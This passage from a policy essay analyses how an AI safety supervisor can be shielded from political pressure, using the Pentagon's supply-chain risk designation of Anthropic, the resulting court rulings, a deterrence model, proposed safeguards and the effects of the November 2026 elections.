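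The timing of the government's evidence damaged its case. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior defence official, dated three days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. On 4 March, the day the company learned of the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The law also required officials to find that no milder measure was reasonably available, but the record didn't show which ones they had considered.

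On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought that restrictions trained into Claude might make it fail when a critical defence system relied on it. The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

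The majority's worry deserves some weight. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier able to withhold critical technology can create a risk without intending sabotage. That is a good reason for the military to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop other companies from using Anthropic's products in their defence work.

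This designation remains in force despite the California ruling, so defence contractors still have to comply with it (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). The government "only had to win once" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the case was still open that month. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

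If a safety supervisor ordered a developer to train its models to refuse certain dangerous requests, the appeals court's reading could allow the Pentagon to treat those refusals as a supply-chain risk. A law creating the supervisor should therefore forbid other agencies from punishing a developer for obeying the supervisor's orders, while leaving those agencies free to choose a different product.

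### "Cooperate" as a legal standard

In an interview published on 19 October, Emil Michael threatened to use export controls on companies that do not cooperate. According to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), he spoke the day after the first full meeting of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force where he is responsible for the government's relations with AI developers. He said that Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model, and that the executive had many other tools, including the Justice Department. He also questioned the motives of companies that call for regulation.

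The threat is credible because the government has used export controls this way before. But "cooperate" could mean fixing a dangerous fault, accepting a contract, or staying quiet in public. The Cato Institute calls threats like this "jawboning", in which officials use the prospect of undisclosed sanctions to push companies into nominally voluntary agreements. It fears that any president could punish a developer for models that seem "too woke" or biased, and argues that the First Amendment protects much of what people do when they build and use AI. It also notes that the FTC intends to treat ideological bias in AI as a deceptive business practice.

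The Cato Institute probably overstates its case when it claims that companies cannot challenge unexplained decisions in court, since Anthropic did so and won a broad ruling in California. Cato's complaint about discretion is harder to dismiss after the Washington ruling, and the case over Fable 5 ended before any judge could rule on the government's reasons.

Arbitrary sanctions also deter badly. Let p₁ be the probability of a sanction if a developer breaks a safety rule, p₀ the probability if it obeys, f the cost of the sanction and G the gain from the breach. Breaking the rule adds only (p₁ − p₀) × f to what the developer expects to lose, so it complies only if

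(p₁ − p₀) × f > G.

Suppose the sanction would cost the developer $2 billion, the breach would bring in $400 million, and the probability of a sanction after a breach, p₁, is 30%. If developers that comply are never sanctioned, the breach adds $600 million to the expected cost, which is more than it brings in, so the developer complies. If officials dislike the company and there is a 15% chance they would sanction it even if it complied, the breach adds only $300 million, so the developer goes ahead. A government that punishes its critics therefore weakens the deterrent effect of its safety rules.

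### Six safeguards

A safety supervisor needs protection from political pressure to spare a favoured company or to punish a disliked one. The safeguards below differ in how much they help with each kind of pressure.

| Safeguard | Against sparing a favourite | Against punishing a critic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory triggers | Officials can say the law obliges them to act | Officials may not act on other grounds | Courts may read loose wording broadly |
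| Published reasons | Effective if officials must also explain inaction | Expose weak or late evidence | Some evidence has to stay secret |
| Quick court review | Makes officials less afraid of a costly mistake | Ends a wrongful order early | Judges often defer on national security |
| Independent funding | Legislators cannot starve the supervisor | Little help | The president may still choose its head |
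| Automatic consequences | Nobody has to decide to begin | Little room to single out a company | Need something countable, and officials may grant waivers |
| Joint action by several governments | Spreads the risk of retaliation | One government's quarrel is not enough | Agreement takes time |

The two Anthropic rulings show how much the wording of a sanction's trigger matters. The laws serve similar purposes, but Lin read one as requiring an adversary who might sabotage a system, while the Washington majority read the other as covering a supplier with no hostile intent. A safety law should list the permitted grounds for sanctions, such as unanswered safety warnings or missing tests, and expressly exclude a company's opinions and choice of customers.

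Officials should have to publish their reasons on the day they act. Anthropic saw some of the documents behind its designation only after it sued. In urgent cases the supervisor could publish a short statement at once and give secret evidence to a judge. It should also have to explain any decision not to impose a sanction its staff recommended. That rule might have helped in the HSBC case, where the public learned of the specialists' recommendation more than three years later.

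Courts would need firm deadlines. The Washington court agreed to hear Anthropic's case quickly, but its judgment came 200 days after the company filed its petition. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, weighing the company's financial losses against the needs of a military in an active conflict. A law could require a hearing within seven days of an emergency order and a ruling within 30. Judges would have less time to study difficult technical evidence, so the court should have its own independent experts.

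Congress can put pressure on a supervisor through its budget. Mortgage companies paid for Fannie Mae's former regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, but Congress had to approve its budget each year. In 2004 a Senate spending bill would have withheld $10 million until the agency replaced its director, who had been investigating Fannie Mae's accounts. An AI supervisor could avoid this by charging developers fees that it can spend without Congress's approval, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency does with banks. Developers should owe these fees several years in advance, because otherwise the supervisor would lose income by shutting down a large one. Independent funding only helps if the supervisor's head is willing to collect it. In February 2025 the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which can draw money from the Federal Reserve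 without asking Congress, declined to request any for the next quarter.

Congress created "prompt corrective action" in 1991, after American bank supervisors had let many failing savings banks stay open. Under these partly automatic rules, supervisors must limit a bank's dividends and growth as its capital falls and, in the worst cases, close it. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that the rules had not prevented widespread losses in the financial crisis, partly because capital falls only after a bank is already in trouble. Regulators can also waive automatic sanctions. After large banks pleaded guilty in 2015, the SEC exempted them from some of the restrictions that would otherwise have followed.

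A missed deadline could trigger a sanction on a developer, which has no capital ratio to serve that purpose. If a developer were 30 days late in repairing a serious fault, the law could make it wait 30 days before its next release. The supervisor could waive the wait only by publishing its reasons within a week. A supervisor afraid to sanction a national champion would then have to defend its leniency in public, whereas now it can do nothing.

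In most cases, the most useful safeguards seem to be sanction triggers written into law, published reasons and fast review, because they help against both kinds of pressure. Automatic consequences work best for breaches that can be counted. The supervisor must still use judgement to decide whether a company's culture is careless, so it also needs independence.

### Home and foreign governments

A home government can order a developer to stop a training run, suspend internal use of a model or remove an executive, whereas a foreign government can usually control little beyond its own market. But the home government gains most from the company's taxes, jobs and military technology, so it has more reason to protect the company.

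A foreign government has less of this conflict of interest, though it risks retaliation and losing access to the best models. When American prosecutors pursued HSBC, a British bank, Britain defended it much as Washington now defends American technology companies in Europe. Garrett also found that foreign companies paid much larger fines on average than American ones. Differences between the cases may explain part of this gap, but it is consistent with prosecutors finding it easier to be strict with another country's leading companies.

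European governments protect their own developers too. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy pushed for the AI Act to let developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves. Mistral, a French company, had lobbied against strict rules. The final law kept binding duties, so the lobbying only partly succeeded.

Foreign governments would have more influence if they acted together. Suppose a model earns $400 million a month, including $16 million in Britain and $160 million in Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan combined. A joint ban would cost the developer ten times as much as a British one. The United States could still retaliate, but tariffs on all of these economies would hurt more American companies and consumers than tariffs on Britain alone. The governments could agree on common tests in advance and let each one decide whether to impose a sanction. If every sanction required unanimous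 agreement, the United States could easily stop one by threatening the most vulnerable member.

American states can also act jointly against a developer that the federal government protects. California and Delaware did so when they negotiated with OpenAI in 2025. States cannot impose tariffs or control exports, but they can sue, and they have power over a company's American operations that foreign governments lack.

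### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the party plans many bills on AI systems and data centres. These majorities are too small to pass a safety law against determined opposition. If all members vote, Democrats need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

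On 29 September, the day he signed the voluntary accord with the developers, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that he keeps the veto and control of federal enforcement until January 2029. Even if a new sanction became law, his appointees would probably decide when to use it. Congress could reduce this problem by letting state attorneys general enforce the law as well.

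The elections will affect access to information sooner. From January, Democratic committee chairs can summon executives and demand documents. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, and they will soon be able to back such requests with subpoenas. They could also demand the evidence behind an export-control order, which would give the public some of the administration's unpublished reasons. Hearings make it harder for officials to favour or punish a company in private, though they are not themselves a sanction.

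State governments may act sooner than Congress. Democrats gained full control of six more states and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which could make joint lawsuits easier. Congress is now also less likely to override state AI laws, since most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed.

A compromise in Washington remains possible. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, hopes the parties will find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In an October survey cited by the National Law Review, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. Trump may find it harder to protect the developers if Republican candidates start losing votes over AI. Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, told McQue that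 the president "changes his mind every day".
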